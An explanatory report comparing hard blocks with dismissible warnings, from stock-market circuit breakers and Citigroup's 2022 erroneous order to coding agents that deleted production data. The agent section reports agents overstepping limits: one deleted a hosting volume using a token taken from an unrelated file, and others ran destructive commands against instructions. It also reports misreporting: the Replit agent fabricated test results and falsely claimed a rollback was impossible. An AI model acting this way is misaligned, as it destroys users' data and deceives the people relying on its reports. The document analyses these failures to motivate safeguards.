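The SEC's first response, in June 2010, was a trial of circuit breakers for individual shares. These paused trading in a share only after its price had moved too far, so the bad trade had already happened. On 31 May 2012 the SEC approved a replacement called "limit up-limit down", which is described in its *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*. The replacement is a hard block, in the terms used above, because it sets a band of permitted prices for each share and rejects trades outside it.

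The band follows the share's average price over the previous five minutes. Write P for that average and b for the permitted percentage:

lowest price = P × (1 − b), highest price = P × (1 + b)

For most large companies, the band extends 5 percent above and below the share's recent average price. If a share has averaged $40, nobody can sell it below $38 or buy it above $42. If trading stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, it pauses for five minutes. Accenture's shares could not have fallen to one cent under this rule. But because the average moves with the price, the band limits how fast a share can fall, but not how far. A share that loses 3 percent every five minutes may never reach the edge of the band.

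The market-wide breakers, which the SEC revised at the same time, do depend on the day's total fall. If the S&P 500 drops 7 percent from the previous close, trading in all US shares stops for 15 minutes. A 13 percent drop stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20 percent drop closes the market for the rest of the day. These breakers stopped trading four times in March 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic reached the United States.

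The bands were a trial until the SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) made them permanent. The LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report* found no need to adjust the percentages, though the exchanges were reviewing a system they operate themselves. Some exchanges now plan to trade through the night, when buyers are scarcer. The SEC (2026) has approved bands for those hours, and a letter from the LULD Plan gives 6 December 2026 as the expected start.

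### 24 August 2015: pauses that did not fit together

The first serious test of the new system came on Monday, 24 August 2015, after worries about the Chinese economy had driven prices down before the US market opened. E-Mini futures fell to their 5 percent limit, and the CME paused them from 9:25 to 9:30 a.m. Traders therefore lost their best guide to prices when they most needed it, in the last five minutes before shares began to trade.

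The New York Stock Exchange opens some shares by hand on turbulent days. By 9:35 on the morning of August 24, 2015, it had opened only 38 percent of its S&P 500 companies, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). The delay disrupted exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Normally, if a fund becomes cheaper than its basket, professional traders buy the fund and sell the shares until the prices match. Because many of the shares were not yet trading, these traders could not be sure what a basket was worth, and the number of orders to buy or sell funds near the current price dropped by more than 90 percent.

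Fund prices repeatedly hit their price bands. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* counts 1,278 trading pauses that day. Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says* reports that more than 1,000 were in just 327 funds and similar products, an average of more than three each. The bands can also interrupt a recovery, because the five-minute average still includes the crash prices and makes a return to a normal price look like a dangerous jump.

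Shares in six of the 41 largest companies fell more than 20 percent below Friday's close soon after they opened, but trading paused in only one of them. At the time, the bands were twice as wide in the first 15 minutes of the day, so a share that opened 10 percent down could lose nearly another 10 percent before reaching its band. In 2019 the SEC stopped doubling the bands at the opening.

The market-wide breaker did not trigger because it relied on old prices. It tracks the S&P 500 index, which used Friday's closing price for any New York share that the exchange had not yet opened. The index therefore showed a fall of 5.2 percent at most, short of the 7 percent needed for a pause. The largest fund that tracks the index fell 7.8 percent, and the shares the fund held fell 8 percent at current prices, which would have been enough to trigger the breaker. It is unclear whether a pause would have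 helped, since the fund hit its low at about 9:35 and was back above its opening price by 9:40. A 15-minute pause could have protected people from selling at the bottom, or it could have delayed a recovery that was already coming.

Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) attributes part of the damage to differences in when and how exchanges responded. The exchanges later agreed to reduce those differences.

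### Sterling in 2016: pausing the smaller market

Shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound fell about 9 percent against the dollar in 38 seconds. Central banks examined the fall in *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017), published by the Bank for International Settlements. The pound first dropped from $1.26 to about $1.25 in eight seconds. Selling was heavy, but banks and other dealers were still quoting normal prices.

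At 00:07:15 the CME's circuit breaker paused sterling futures for ten seconds. The currency itself kept trading elsewhere, but the gap between buying and selling prices there widened sharply as the pause began. Nineteen seconds later the pound was at $1.20, and several trading platforms had run out of buy orders. The pound touched $1.1491 at 00:07:41. The futures, meanwhile, had reopened and hit their daily price limit, and at 00:09:29 the CME paused them again, this time for two minutes.

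Some automated dealers relied on futures to set their own prices and offset their risk. When futures trading stopped, these dealers had less information for setting prices, and some withdrew. The central banks could not separate the effect of the halts from that of the price fall, so they concluded only that the halts may have made the disorder worse.

The CME had used a similar pause in 2010 with a much better result, most likely because the two markets differ. The E-Mini leads the prices of US shares, so pausing it interrupted the selling at its source. But the CME normally handled only about 5 to 10 percent of sterling trading. Pausing that trading left most of the selling unaffected, while removing information and a means of reducing risk.

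Much of that selling was probably automatic. Banks that had sold currency options, contracts whose value depends on the exchange rate, had to sell pounds as the rate fell to limit their risk. Customers' stop orders added to the selling. The report estimates that the two together could have required sales of up to £3.5 billion, while the two main trading venues handled just over £2 billion in the ten minutes around the crash.

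Dealers' own trading pauses prolonged the disorder. They lasted between two and 30 minutes, and many firms could not resume trading without a manager's approval. Some firms had less experienced staff on duty at that hour. By 00:20 the pound had settled about 2 percent below its earlier level, and no major bank suffered a material loss.

### Markets with no common breaker, and falls that do not reverse

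Cryptocurrency exchanges have no shared circuit breaker. Many let customers trade with borrowed money and automatically close a customer's position when the collateral no longer covers the risk. On 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened new tariffs on Chinese goods, falling prices set off these closures, and the resulting sales pushed prices down further. CoinGlass, a company that tracks such trading, counted about $19 billion of forced closures in 24 hours. A customer whose position the exchange had closed at the low gained nothing when prices recovered. One exchange could have paused, but as with sterling, trading would have continued elsewhere.

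South Korea has a market-wide circuit breaker and has used it often in 2026. Trading stops for 20 minutes if the main share index, the KOSPI, stays at least 8 percent down for one minute, and then a ten-minute auction collects orders and trades them at a single price, according to UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026). Another rule, the "sidecar", suspends only program trading. It halted program selling on 2 February after share futures fell more than 5 percent, according to Mint's *South Korea halts program selling as KOSPI slides over 5%*.

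On 6 November the circuit breaker stopped trading at 9:03 a.m., for the tenth time that year, according to UA.News' *South Korea halts KOSPI trading for 20 minutes*. The Standard's *Global stocks crumble on AI worries* (2026) reported that investors feared the result of the US midterm elections would slow spending on artificial intelligence. Korea's largest companies make chips for AI. Despite the halt, the KOSPI closed 6 percent down, according to Protos' *Nasdaq suffers record $2.3 trillion loss as AI sell-off deepens*. It had closed 7.57 percent down after an earlier halt on 15 October.

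The breaker could have worked despite these small recoveries. In 2010, buyers were missing for a few minutes and came back when they had time to act. In Korea, many investors had changed their minds about what the shares were worth, and a 20-minute pause gave them no reason to change back. The halts may have prevented a deeper fall, but the closing prices are not enough to tell. The halts also did not cover every linked market. US funds that hold Korean shares can keep trading while Seoul is closed, at prices that may drift from the value of the shares.

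## Citigroup's 2022 order: warnings that could be dismissed

A bank can stop a mistaken order before it reaches the market, while an exchange can pause trading only after prices have moved. Citigroup had several chances to stop one on the morning of 2 May 2022, when a trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of European shares created an order to sell $444 billion. The trader clicked through two warning windows, and Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest.

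Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, investigated, and Citigroup settled with both. Most of what follows comes from each regulator's *Final Notice* (2024).

### One number in the wrong box

A client wanted to sell futures on a global share index. The deal would leave Citigroup with a position of about $1 billion that would lose money if shares fell. To reduce this risk, the trader planned to sell some of the shares in the index, starting with $58 million of European ones.

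A spreadsheet tool that traders could use to prepare such orders was unavailable, so at 08:54 the trader entered the order directly into Citigroup's order management system. The system accepted the size of an order in either of two boxes. "Notional" meant its value in dollars, and "Quantity" meant the number of units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity box. One unit was worth $7,684.40:

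58 million × $7,684.40 ≈ $446 billion

This is close to the regulators' figure of $444 billion, more than 7,000 times the intended amount. The system turned the entry into a basket of sell orders for 349 stocks in 13 countries.

The trader did check the size. Another box normally showed the basket's value, which the system calculated by multiplying the quantity by the index's price at the previous close. That morning the price feed was not working, and the system used −1 as the price, so the box showed −58,000,000. An empty box would have been safer, because the trader saw the expected number and clicked "Execute". Other boxes on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not look at them.

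### 711 messages in one window

At 08:56 a window opened with 711 messages, of which only the first 18 were visible. To read them all, the trader would have had to scroll through about 40 screens. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and chose to override without scrolling down.

Sixty-five of the messages were hard blocks, which applied to any single order worth more than $2 billion or for more than 200 million shares. They cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion. The other 646 messages were soft warnings, mostly for orders worth more than $50 million or exceeding 30 percent of a stock's average daily trading.

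One soft warning did address the actual mistake, because it applied to any basket worth more than $100 million. But the system lacked the market data to calculate the basket's value, so it reported only that it could not find the value. This message was at the bottom of the list.

A second window, "Final Trade Confirmation", then showed 291 remaining orders with a total value of about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK".

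| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refused by the execution system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Passed to the selling algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended during the selling | 242 | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The seven refused orders failed because of missing data and markets closed for a public holiday. Together, these refusals and the hard blocks stopped $255 billion before any selling.

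### Why the trader clicked through

The intended order would almost certainly not have set off any of the size warnings. It was for $58 million spread over 349 stocks, an average of about $166,000 each, far below the $50 million threshold. A window full of size warnings should therefore have been alarming, but Citigroup used the same window for much less serious messages.

In November 2020, a trader on the same desk had already closed a window containing a warning about price limits and sent orders on with the wrong limits attached. The trader explained that the window appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. Citigroup lost little money in that incident.

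Suppose a trader sees a dismissible warning ten times a day and makes one serious mistake every two years. The trader will dismiss about 5,000 unnecessary warnings for each one that matters. Dismissing them quickly nearly always saves time, so it can become a habit. Users of coding agents can form the same habit when they approve one action after another. Citigroup's managers could not tell how strong the habit was among their traders. In August 2020, the firm's internal auditors found that nobody in the region checked whether traders' overrides of soft warnings were appropriate.

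The number of messages cannot fully explain the mistake, because the second window was short and showed a total of $196 billion. The regulators do not say why the trader accepted that total. The trader had already checked the value once and seen the expected figure, and the window's title suggests that it was a routine last step. If the trader treated it as one, a clearer first window might not have been enough. Requiring the trader to type the intended value would have been a stronger check, because the system could have compared $58 million with $196 billion.

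### What a limit on the total would have done

Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013, but the bank had not extended it to London. In 2022 the New York limit was $4 billion. Both regulators call this block the primary control against mistakes in basket size, and the FCA concludes that it would have cancelled every order.

The $4 billion limit did not need to be precise, because it was 69 times the intended order and less than a hundredth of the mistaken one. Knight would have had to weigh a tight capital limit against normal business, whereas no plausible hedge on this Citigroup desk came close to $444 billion.

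The soft warning on the basket's total could not calculate the value that morning, and a hard block relying on the same calculation might have had the same problem. To be safe, the block must also reject any basket whose value it cannot calculate.

The existing hard blocks applied to each order separately. They removed more than half the basket's value, but the remaining $196 billion was over 3,000 times what the trader intended. The same limits would have been enough if the system had cancelled the whole basket whenever any order broke one. Traders would then sometimes have to re-enter an otherwise correct basket because of one bad order, which seems acceptable.

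Citigroup also had a hard block on orders above 95 percent of a stock's average daily trading volume. It covered orders sent straight to the market but not orders sent through the selling algorithms. According to the FCA, this block too would have stopped the entire basket if it had applied to them.

Traders can also get around a hard block if they can raise its limit. In a separate Citigroup system for quoting prices, traders changed the maximum value about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval. They did not know they needed approval, and most of the changes were not increases.

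### Fourteen minutes of selling

| London time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:54 | The trader enters 58 million as the quantity |
| 08:56 | The trader overrides the soft warnings |
| 08:56:40 | The selling algorithm starts work |
| 09:07 | The trader sees an unexpected position |
| 09:10:30 | The trader cancels the remaining orders |
| 09:31 | A risk team sends its first e-mail about the orders |

There were therefore just under 14 minutes to intervene, and more than ten had passed before the trader noticed the mistake. He found it by chance, while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The risk system showed a fast-growing position of $800 million that gained when shares fell, instead of the expected position of about $1.1 billion that gained when they rose.

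The person who had entered the order easily identified the problem, but cancelling the order took several attempts. The regulators do not say why the first attempts failed. Trading rules require firms to have a kill switch that immediately cancels all unfilled orders. If the $800 million consisted mainly of mistaken sales, about two-fifths of the damage happened in the last three and a half minutes.

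Two teams were supposed to notice such problems sooner. The desk that normally monitored these orders was on scheduled leave and had handed its duties to another desk at 08:48. Within six seconds of the algorithm starting, the substitute desk's screen received 284 alerts, each for an order worth more than $25 million. The screen also showed that all the orders came from one trader. But the desk usually looked after outside clients, who were asking why the market was falling, and its staff telephoned other desks and read the news to find out. They learned that Citigroup was involved only when a senior manager told them, after the trader had cancelled.

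The second team watched for signs of disorderly markets, but its software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team e-mailed the substitute desk 20 minutes after the cancellation, got no reply and followed up four hours later. The Prudential Regulation Authority believes that the trader could have cancelled at once if someone had passed on the 284 alerts. A phone call at 08:58 would have prevented most of the sales, though it would have been far less reliable than a hard block.

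### The schedule that slowed the sales

The trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads an order over the day. It divides each large order into small ones and sizes them according to how much of the stock usually trades at that time. Traders use it to get close to the day's average price. On 2 May it also acted as a rate limit, although nobody had chosen it for that purpose:

$1.4 billion ÷ $189 billion ≈ 0.7 percent

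Before the trader cancelled the order, the algorithm had sold less than 1 percent of what it received. It based its selling pace on past trading volumes, so unlike the fund manager's program in 2010, it did not speed up when the market became busy.

Sales were slower than the schedule alone would explain. About seven and a half hours of trading remained, so an even pace would have sold roughly 3 percent of the orders, or nearly $6 billion, in 14 minutes. The algorithm sold about a quarter of that. Four automatic controls had suspended 242 of the orders, most of them because the algorithm was sending messages too fast. A shortage of buyers may also have slowed the sales.

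One of these controls suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved 15 percent, and it caught only eight orders. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, and had not reviewed it since. Both regulators conclude that the old threshold would have reduced the sales, though the control could have acted only after prices had fallen 5 percent.

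In May 2021, a software bug switched off the control against duplicate orders in Citigroup's router, which then sent about 600 orders a second for a single stock. The exchange noticed the problem first. Citigroup's staff stopped the router 18 minutes later, at 14:45, by which time it had generated more than a million orders.

At 600 orders a second, a program would send about 498,000 orders in the time the trader took to cancel. If each sold $50,000 of shares, the total would be about $25 billion, nearly 18 times the actual amount. Buyers would probably have run out before sales reached that total, because the FCA's finding about the 95 percent block implies that every order in the basket was for roughly a full day's trading or more. An algorithm selling at full speed would have pushed prices down until exchanges paused trading or no buy orders remained, perhaps before the trader had looked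 at the risk system.

A person made the original mistake, but software turned one number into hundreds of orders and sold shares across Europe within minutes. European regulators treat this as algorithmic trading even when a person approves the order. The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) explains that an algorithm has still determined parts of the order.

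### The crash, the loss and the fines

An index of large European companies outside Britain fell just over 4 percent within five minutes of the first sales. Sweden was hit hardest. Its main index fell 7.9 percent before closing 1.9 percent below its opening level, according to *One Citi trader’s bungled inputting error sparked a flash crash in European* (Mellor, 2022). At the lowest point, European shares had lost €300 billion.

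That is more than 200 times the value of the shares Citigroup sold, partly because a lower price reduces the value of every share in a company, including those nobody is selling. Trading was also thin because of a public holiday in Britain. An investment manager quoted in Bloomberg's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades* blamed other firms' algorithms and stop orders more than the mistake itself.

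Regulators describe the cause differently. The FCA writes only that the sales "coincided" with the fall, while Banking Dive reports that Germany's regulator, BaFin, said Citigroup's failures led to the crash. FX Empire reports that Nasdaq, which runs the Stockholm exchange, attributed the drop to a single sell order. This and the timing support BaFin's account. It is still unclear how much of the fall came from other sellers.

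Nasdaq found no reason to cancel the trades. Citigroup said it had "identified the error and corrected it" within minutes, but the correction applied only to shares not yet sold. The bank lost $48 million, or about 3.4 cents for every dollar of shares sold. At the same rate, selling the full $189 billion would have cost about $6.5 billion, and probably more, because prices would have fallen further.

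The two British regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million, about $78 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority's share was its first penalty under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the regulator. BaFin fined Citigroup's Frankfurt company €12.975 million (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024), which Sims and Huebner link to the same mistake. Together the three fines were almost twice the trading loss.

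### Hard blocks after 2022

Citigroup gave its London desk the $4 billion hard block on 13 May 2022, 11 days after the crash. It also lowered the limit for a single order from $2 billion to $250 million. An outside reviewer found that Citigroup had tested each system separately but had never followed an order through all of them, so it had not examined what would happen if a trader wrongly overrode a soft warning.

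After the crash, ESMA and national regulators reviewed other firms' checks on orders across the EU and found practices "often divergent and not always robust". ESMA's guidance requires hard blocks and strongly recommends soft warnings, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) was more positive. It examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate checks at all of them. At many of these firms, an order that breaks a limit cannot leave the firm's internal gateway. But the sample did not include banks such as Citigroup.

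## Coding agents that deleted production data

At Citigroup, a person typed the wrong number and then had two chances to notice the mistake. Developers using a coding agent may have no such chance, and many let the agent run for long stretches without checking on it.

Six incidents drew wide attention between July 2025 and October 2026. An agent deleted live data in five of them, and the sixth probably did not involve an agent.

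| Incident | What was lost | Time taken | Who noticed | Whose word it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | About 2,400 business records | Not reported | The user, on returning to the project | The user, with screenshots |
| Claude Code, February 2026 | 2.5 years of course records | Not reported | The user, when the site went down | The user |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A production database and its backups | 9 seconds | The customer, within 10 minutes | The customer and the host |
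| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 22 tables of a personal website | Up to 10 minutes | The agent, after a few minutes | One Reddit post |
| Claude Code, September 2026 | 48,218 files | 103 seconds | The agent | One Reddit post, since deleted |
| Swedish television, October 2026 | A finished season | Not reported | Not reported | Unnamed sources, whom the broadcaster contradicts |

### PocketOS: one request to the hosting company

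PocketOS had set Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to run Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model of the AI company Anthropic. The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with the keys or passwords that programs use to identify themselves.

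Without stopping to ask, the agent set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway keeps a customer's data. That required an API token, so the agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses for its services. Crane writes that nobody at the company knew the token could also delete volumes.

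The agent then sent Railway a single request containing the token, the instruction "volumeDelete" and the volume's ID. Railway's API checked that the token was valid and deleted the volume. This erased the backups along with the production database because Railway stored both in the same volume.

Crane does not describe how he found out about the deletion. Within ten minutes he had written publicly to Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, but the deletion had finished long before. Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible".

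Crane writes in his post that the agent acted entirely on its own initiative. Abdelwahab agrees that nobody had told it to delete a database, even though a customer request would have given Railway a convenient defence. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) instead reports that the agent was optimising infrastructure and misread a command to "clean up unused resources", which would mean that someone had asked for a deletion and the agent only chose the wrong target. The article attributes this version to Crane, but his post contains no such command.

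Reports also disagree about whether the data came back, but only because Crane wrote before Railway had recovered the database.

The simplest safeguard would have been the 48-hour delay that Railway already applied to deletions made through its dashboard. A scoped credential, which permits only named operations on named resources, would also have worked, but the two companies disagree about whether Railway offered one. Crane writes that customers could not restrict a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that they could limit one to a single project or environment. He says PocketOS's token had the widest access available because the page for creating tokens did not make the choice of access level obvious.

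Both descriptions seem partly right. Railway would have rejected the request if the token had worked only in staging. But PocketOS presumably needed the token to manage the web addresses of its live service, and a token limited to production might still have been able to delete the production volume. Only limiting which operations the token could perform would certainly have prevented that. Abdelwahab describes only one of the options he lists, a login system for outside applications, as having such fine permissions.

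### Replit and SaaStr: deletion during a code freeze

Replit is an online service where an agent builds and runs applications from plain-language requests, a practice known as "vibe coding". In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an application around a database of business contacts. He had worked with the agent for nine days, according to a press article reposted as *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. He told it to freeze the code, and when he returned to the project, the data were gone.

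The database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. Fortune (2025) describes the freeze as a protective measure intended to prevent any change to production systems. Lemkin's post of 18 July, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, suggests that the freeze was only a request to the agent. He wrote that he had been excited to get back to Replit that morning "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes", and that the deletion came later the same day. A hard block would have rejected changes during the earlier freezes as well.

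The agent then fabricated test results and data and incorrectly told him that a rollback was impossible, according to AI Incident Database's *SaaStr*. A rollback returns an application to an earlier saved state. The Stack notes that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback that also reversed database changes. Replit did recover the data.

Lemkin relied on the agent to report its own actions, so these false statements made his information about the results unreliable. Invented records make a damaged application look healthy, and invented test results hide faults that a real test would have found, so both can delay discovery of a problem. After Lemkin learned of the deletion, the agent's claim about the rollback made a reversible action look irreversible. A user who believes such a claim may start rebuilding by hand, or write new data over a copy that the host could have restored.

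Citigroup's trader also received a false signal, but other boxes on the same screen showed the right total. Someone using a coding agent can get a second source by running a separate program that counts the records in the database and sends an alert when the number drops sharply. The alert would come too late to prevent a deletion, but it would not depend on the agent's description.

To prevent the deletion, Replit or Lemkin would have needed to have the agent work on a separate copy of the database, with no write access to the live one. The agent would then have been unable to break the freeze.

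### Claude Code: the right command with the wrong record

*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by the engineer Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata), is the most detailed account of any of these incidents. Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a new website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. To save $5 to $10 a month, he decided to put it on the same infrastructure as an existing platform for online courses, although Claude had recommended keeping the two separate.

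Grigorev managed the infrastructure with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers, networks and databases according to a written description. Terraform records what it has created in a state file. He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one.

At about 10 p.m. on 26 February 2026, Terraform therefore found no record of any existing infrastructure and began creating everything again. Grigorev saw a long list of new items, cancelled the command and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. While the agent worked, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so it could compare the two sets. He did not notice that the agent had unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the live course platform.

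The agent then wrote that it could not finish the job with its current approach and would run "terraform destroy", which deletes every resource listed in the state file. Grigorev read the message and let the agent continue, because it seemed logical to use Terraform to remove what Terraform had created. The command would have removed duplicates if the agent had still been using the earlier state file, but it was now using the old one, so the command removed the course platform's database, network and servers, along with 2.5 years of students' homework, projects and rankings.

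As with Knight's return to its old code, a sensible repair became destructive because of a setting that nobody was looking at.

Grigorev discovered the deletion at about 11 p.m., when he found the course website down. Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the deletion also required the swapped state file and a command that nobody checked against that file.

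AWS has a deletion protection setting that would have saved the database by rejecting any attempt to delete it until someone switched the setting off. Terraform normally lists what it will destroy and waits for a person to type "yes", but alexeyondata records that the agent's command included automatic approval. An unexpectedly long list had alerted Grigorev an hour earlier, and a list containing his live database might have alerted him again.

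### Claude Opus 5: a live database in place of a disposable one

In July 2026 a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and allowed it to run commands without approval. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) retells the developer's Reddit post, which is the only evidence for the incident.

The agent was using Prisma, a program that manages a database's structure. Prisma saves each structural change as a migration. To compare the saved migrations with another version of the structure, it replays them in a "shadow" database, which it empties first because nobody is supposed to keep anything there. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the address of the shadow database.

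Prisma emptied all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. It then began to rebuild them from outdated migrations that did not include two of the tables, so those two disappeared. Backups saved much of the content.

A few minutes later the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, and then that it was to blame for destroying the database. These messages made the outcome clear to the developer, but only after the tables were empty.

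The command was "prisma migrate diff", which sounds like a harmless comparison. A filter for words such as "delete" or "drop" would have allowed it, and a person approving commands quickly might have too. Antipov reports advice to require confirmation for all "prisma migrate" commands, which would at least have paused this one. A read-only database account would have been more reliable, because the database would have blocked any attempt to empty its tables, whatever the command was called.

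### Files that disappeared through linked folders

In September 2026, a developer named Craig asked Claude Code to make 11 repairs to software for analysing historical stock-option prices. He told it to copy the relevant files, work on the copies and leave the originals alone, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. Ten repairs went smoothly. For the last one, the agent had to rebuild a test copy of the project.

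The old test copy contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows folder that looks normal but points to another location, in this case back to the live project. The agent wrote its own script to clear out the old copy. The script passed through the junctions and deleted the live files as well:

55,550 files deleted − 7,332 intended = 48,218 live files

The script included a precaution, but accounts differ on why it failed. According to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, the script avoided symbolic links, another kind of pointer, but its check missed junctions, which are technically different. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* says the script protected the linked folders themselves but not the folders inside them. Without the original post, it is hard to tell which account is right.

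The deletion took 103 seconds, or about 540 files a second. The loss became irreversible file by file, as Knight's did trade by trade, so stopping the script after 30 seconds would have spared about 39,000 of the 55,550 files, but nobody stopped it. The agent reported the damage itself, in a message that began "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something." The script had also destroyed the local version history, which Craig might otherwise have used to restore the files.

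If the agent's Windows account had been able to read the live folder but not change it, Windows would have refused all 48,218 deletions. A cap on the number of deletions would have been a cruder safeguard. The test copy held 7,332 ordinary files, so a cap of 8,000 would have allowed the intended work and stopped the script after about 15 seconds, but Craig could still have lost several thousand live files, depending on the order in which the script deleted them.

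### The Swedish television season

On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show due to start on 22 November. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*), who said that the production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to the server.

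The broadcaster, TV4, at first confirmed only a technical breakdown and did not know of the claim about AI (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*). The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* describes what followed that day. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, denied that an agent had acted on its own and said the main problem was that Mastiff's backup had failed. At about 3 p.m., TV4 announced that its investigation had found a "human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment.

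Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, published the next day, still named an AI agent in its headline but mentioned TV4's finding in the text. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* said Lindqvist had not ruled AI out entirely, which may reflect her earlier statement. By 19 October, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) was reporting human error with no AI involved.

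This case should not count as a deletion by an agent, because the account of a named company that investigated the loss is better evidence than unnamed sources. However, TV4 has not published its investigation, and it might prefer to avoid an AI scandal around its show. Nobody has reported how long the deletion took or who discovered it. A soft delete on the server would have protected the season whether a person or an agent deleted it. The raw footage survived, and TV4 now plans to show the recut season in 2027.

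### Why instructions did not act as gates

In at least four of the five agent cases, the user had given the agent an instruction that should have prevented the damage. Lemkin declared a freeze and had also instructed the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025). Craig told his agent to leave the originals alone. Grigorev asked the agent to remove only duplicates. PocketOS's project rules emphatically banned guessing.

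The model reads an instruction of this kind along with the user's request, the contents of files and any error messages. The instruction makes some commands less likely, but once the model has produced a command, the tool runs it, and in these cases nothing checked the command against the instruction first. Railway's API received a token and a volume number but not PocketOS's rules. Crane calls such rules "advisory, not enforcing" and wants the API and the token system to enforce them.

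Even an instruction that nearly always works gives poor protection against a loss that needs to happen only once. Write p for the chance that the agent breaks the instruction on one occasion, and n for the number of occasions. If the occasions are independent, the chance of at least one breach is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent has a destructive shortcut available 50 times a working day, and each time has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking it against instructions, the chance that it does so at least once in a year of 250 working days is about 71 percent. Better wording of the instructions could lower the risk each time and is worth doing, but a server that blocks the deletion works however often the agent attempts it.

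In several of these cases, obeying instructions would not have been enough, because the agent had the facts wrong. Craig's agent wrote a script that was meant to avoid linked folders but did not. The agent using Prisma supplied the wrong address, and Grigorev's agent ran a command that would have done what he asked if the state file had listed only duplicates. An instruction never to delete production data does not protect data that the agent has mistaken for something else. Abdelwahab similarly writes that an agent often has no accurate idea of the difference between production and staging.

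Instructions also cover only the situations their writers anticipated. PocketOS's agent later quoted a rule from Cursor that prohibited destructive commands in Git, the program developers use to track versions of their code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a disk at a hosting company is far more serious, but the rule didn't cover it because it isn't a Git command. A person would apply the same caution anyway, but a model may not, and PocketOS had no protection against that failure.

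The Replit case is the clearest example of an agent not following its instructions. The freeze covered every change, so the agent could have followed it without identifying which database was live.

### What an agent's confession can prove

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent replied that it had guessed deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presents this reply as "the agent on the record, in writing". Many news reports centred on it.

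The reply is weak evidence of the agent's reasons. A language model generates its answer from the conversation so far, which here included the rules, the commands and a question from a user whose database had just been deleted. A list of broken rules with an apology is a likely answer to such a question, whether or not it describes what led to the command. The explanation can be compared only with the text the model generated while choosing the command, if the software saved it, and even that text might be incomplete.

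Parts of the reply can still be checked against Cursor's log, which would show whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation before sending the request and whether anyone had asked for a deletion. The agent's claim to have guessed that the volume belonged only to staging cannot be checked this way. That claim matters most for preventing another accident, because its truth determines whether the agent was mistaken about the facts or knew the risk and went ahead. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to take the details "with a grain of salt" because some of them came from the chatbot itself.

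The Replit agent's explanation deserves even less trust. According to SFist, it said it had "panicked" and called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment". But it had just given Lemkin false information about whether he could recover his data, and since it was wrong about a documented feature, there is no reason to believe what it said about its motives. Lemkin's charge that it tried to cover up the deletion also goes further than the evidence. The false statements are on record, but models also invent results when there is nothing to hide.

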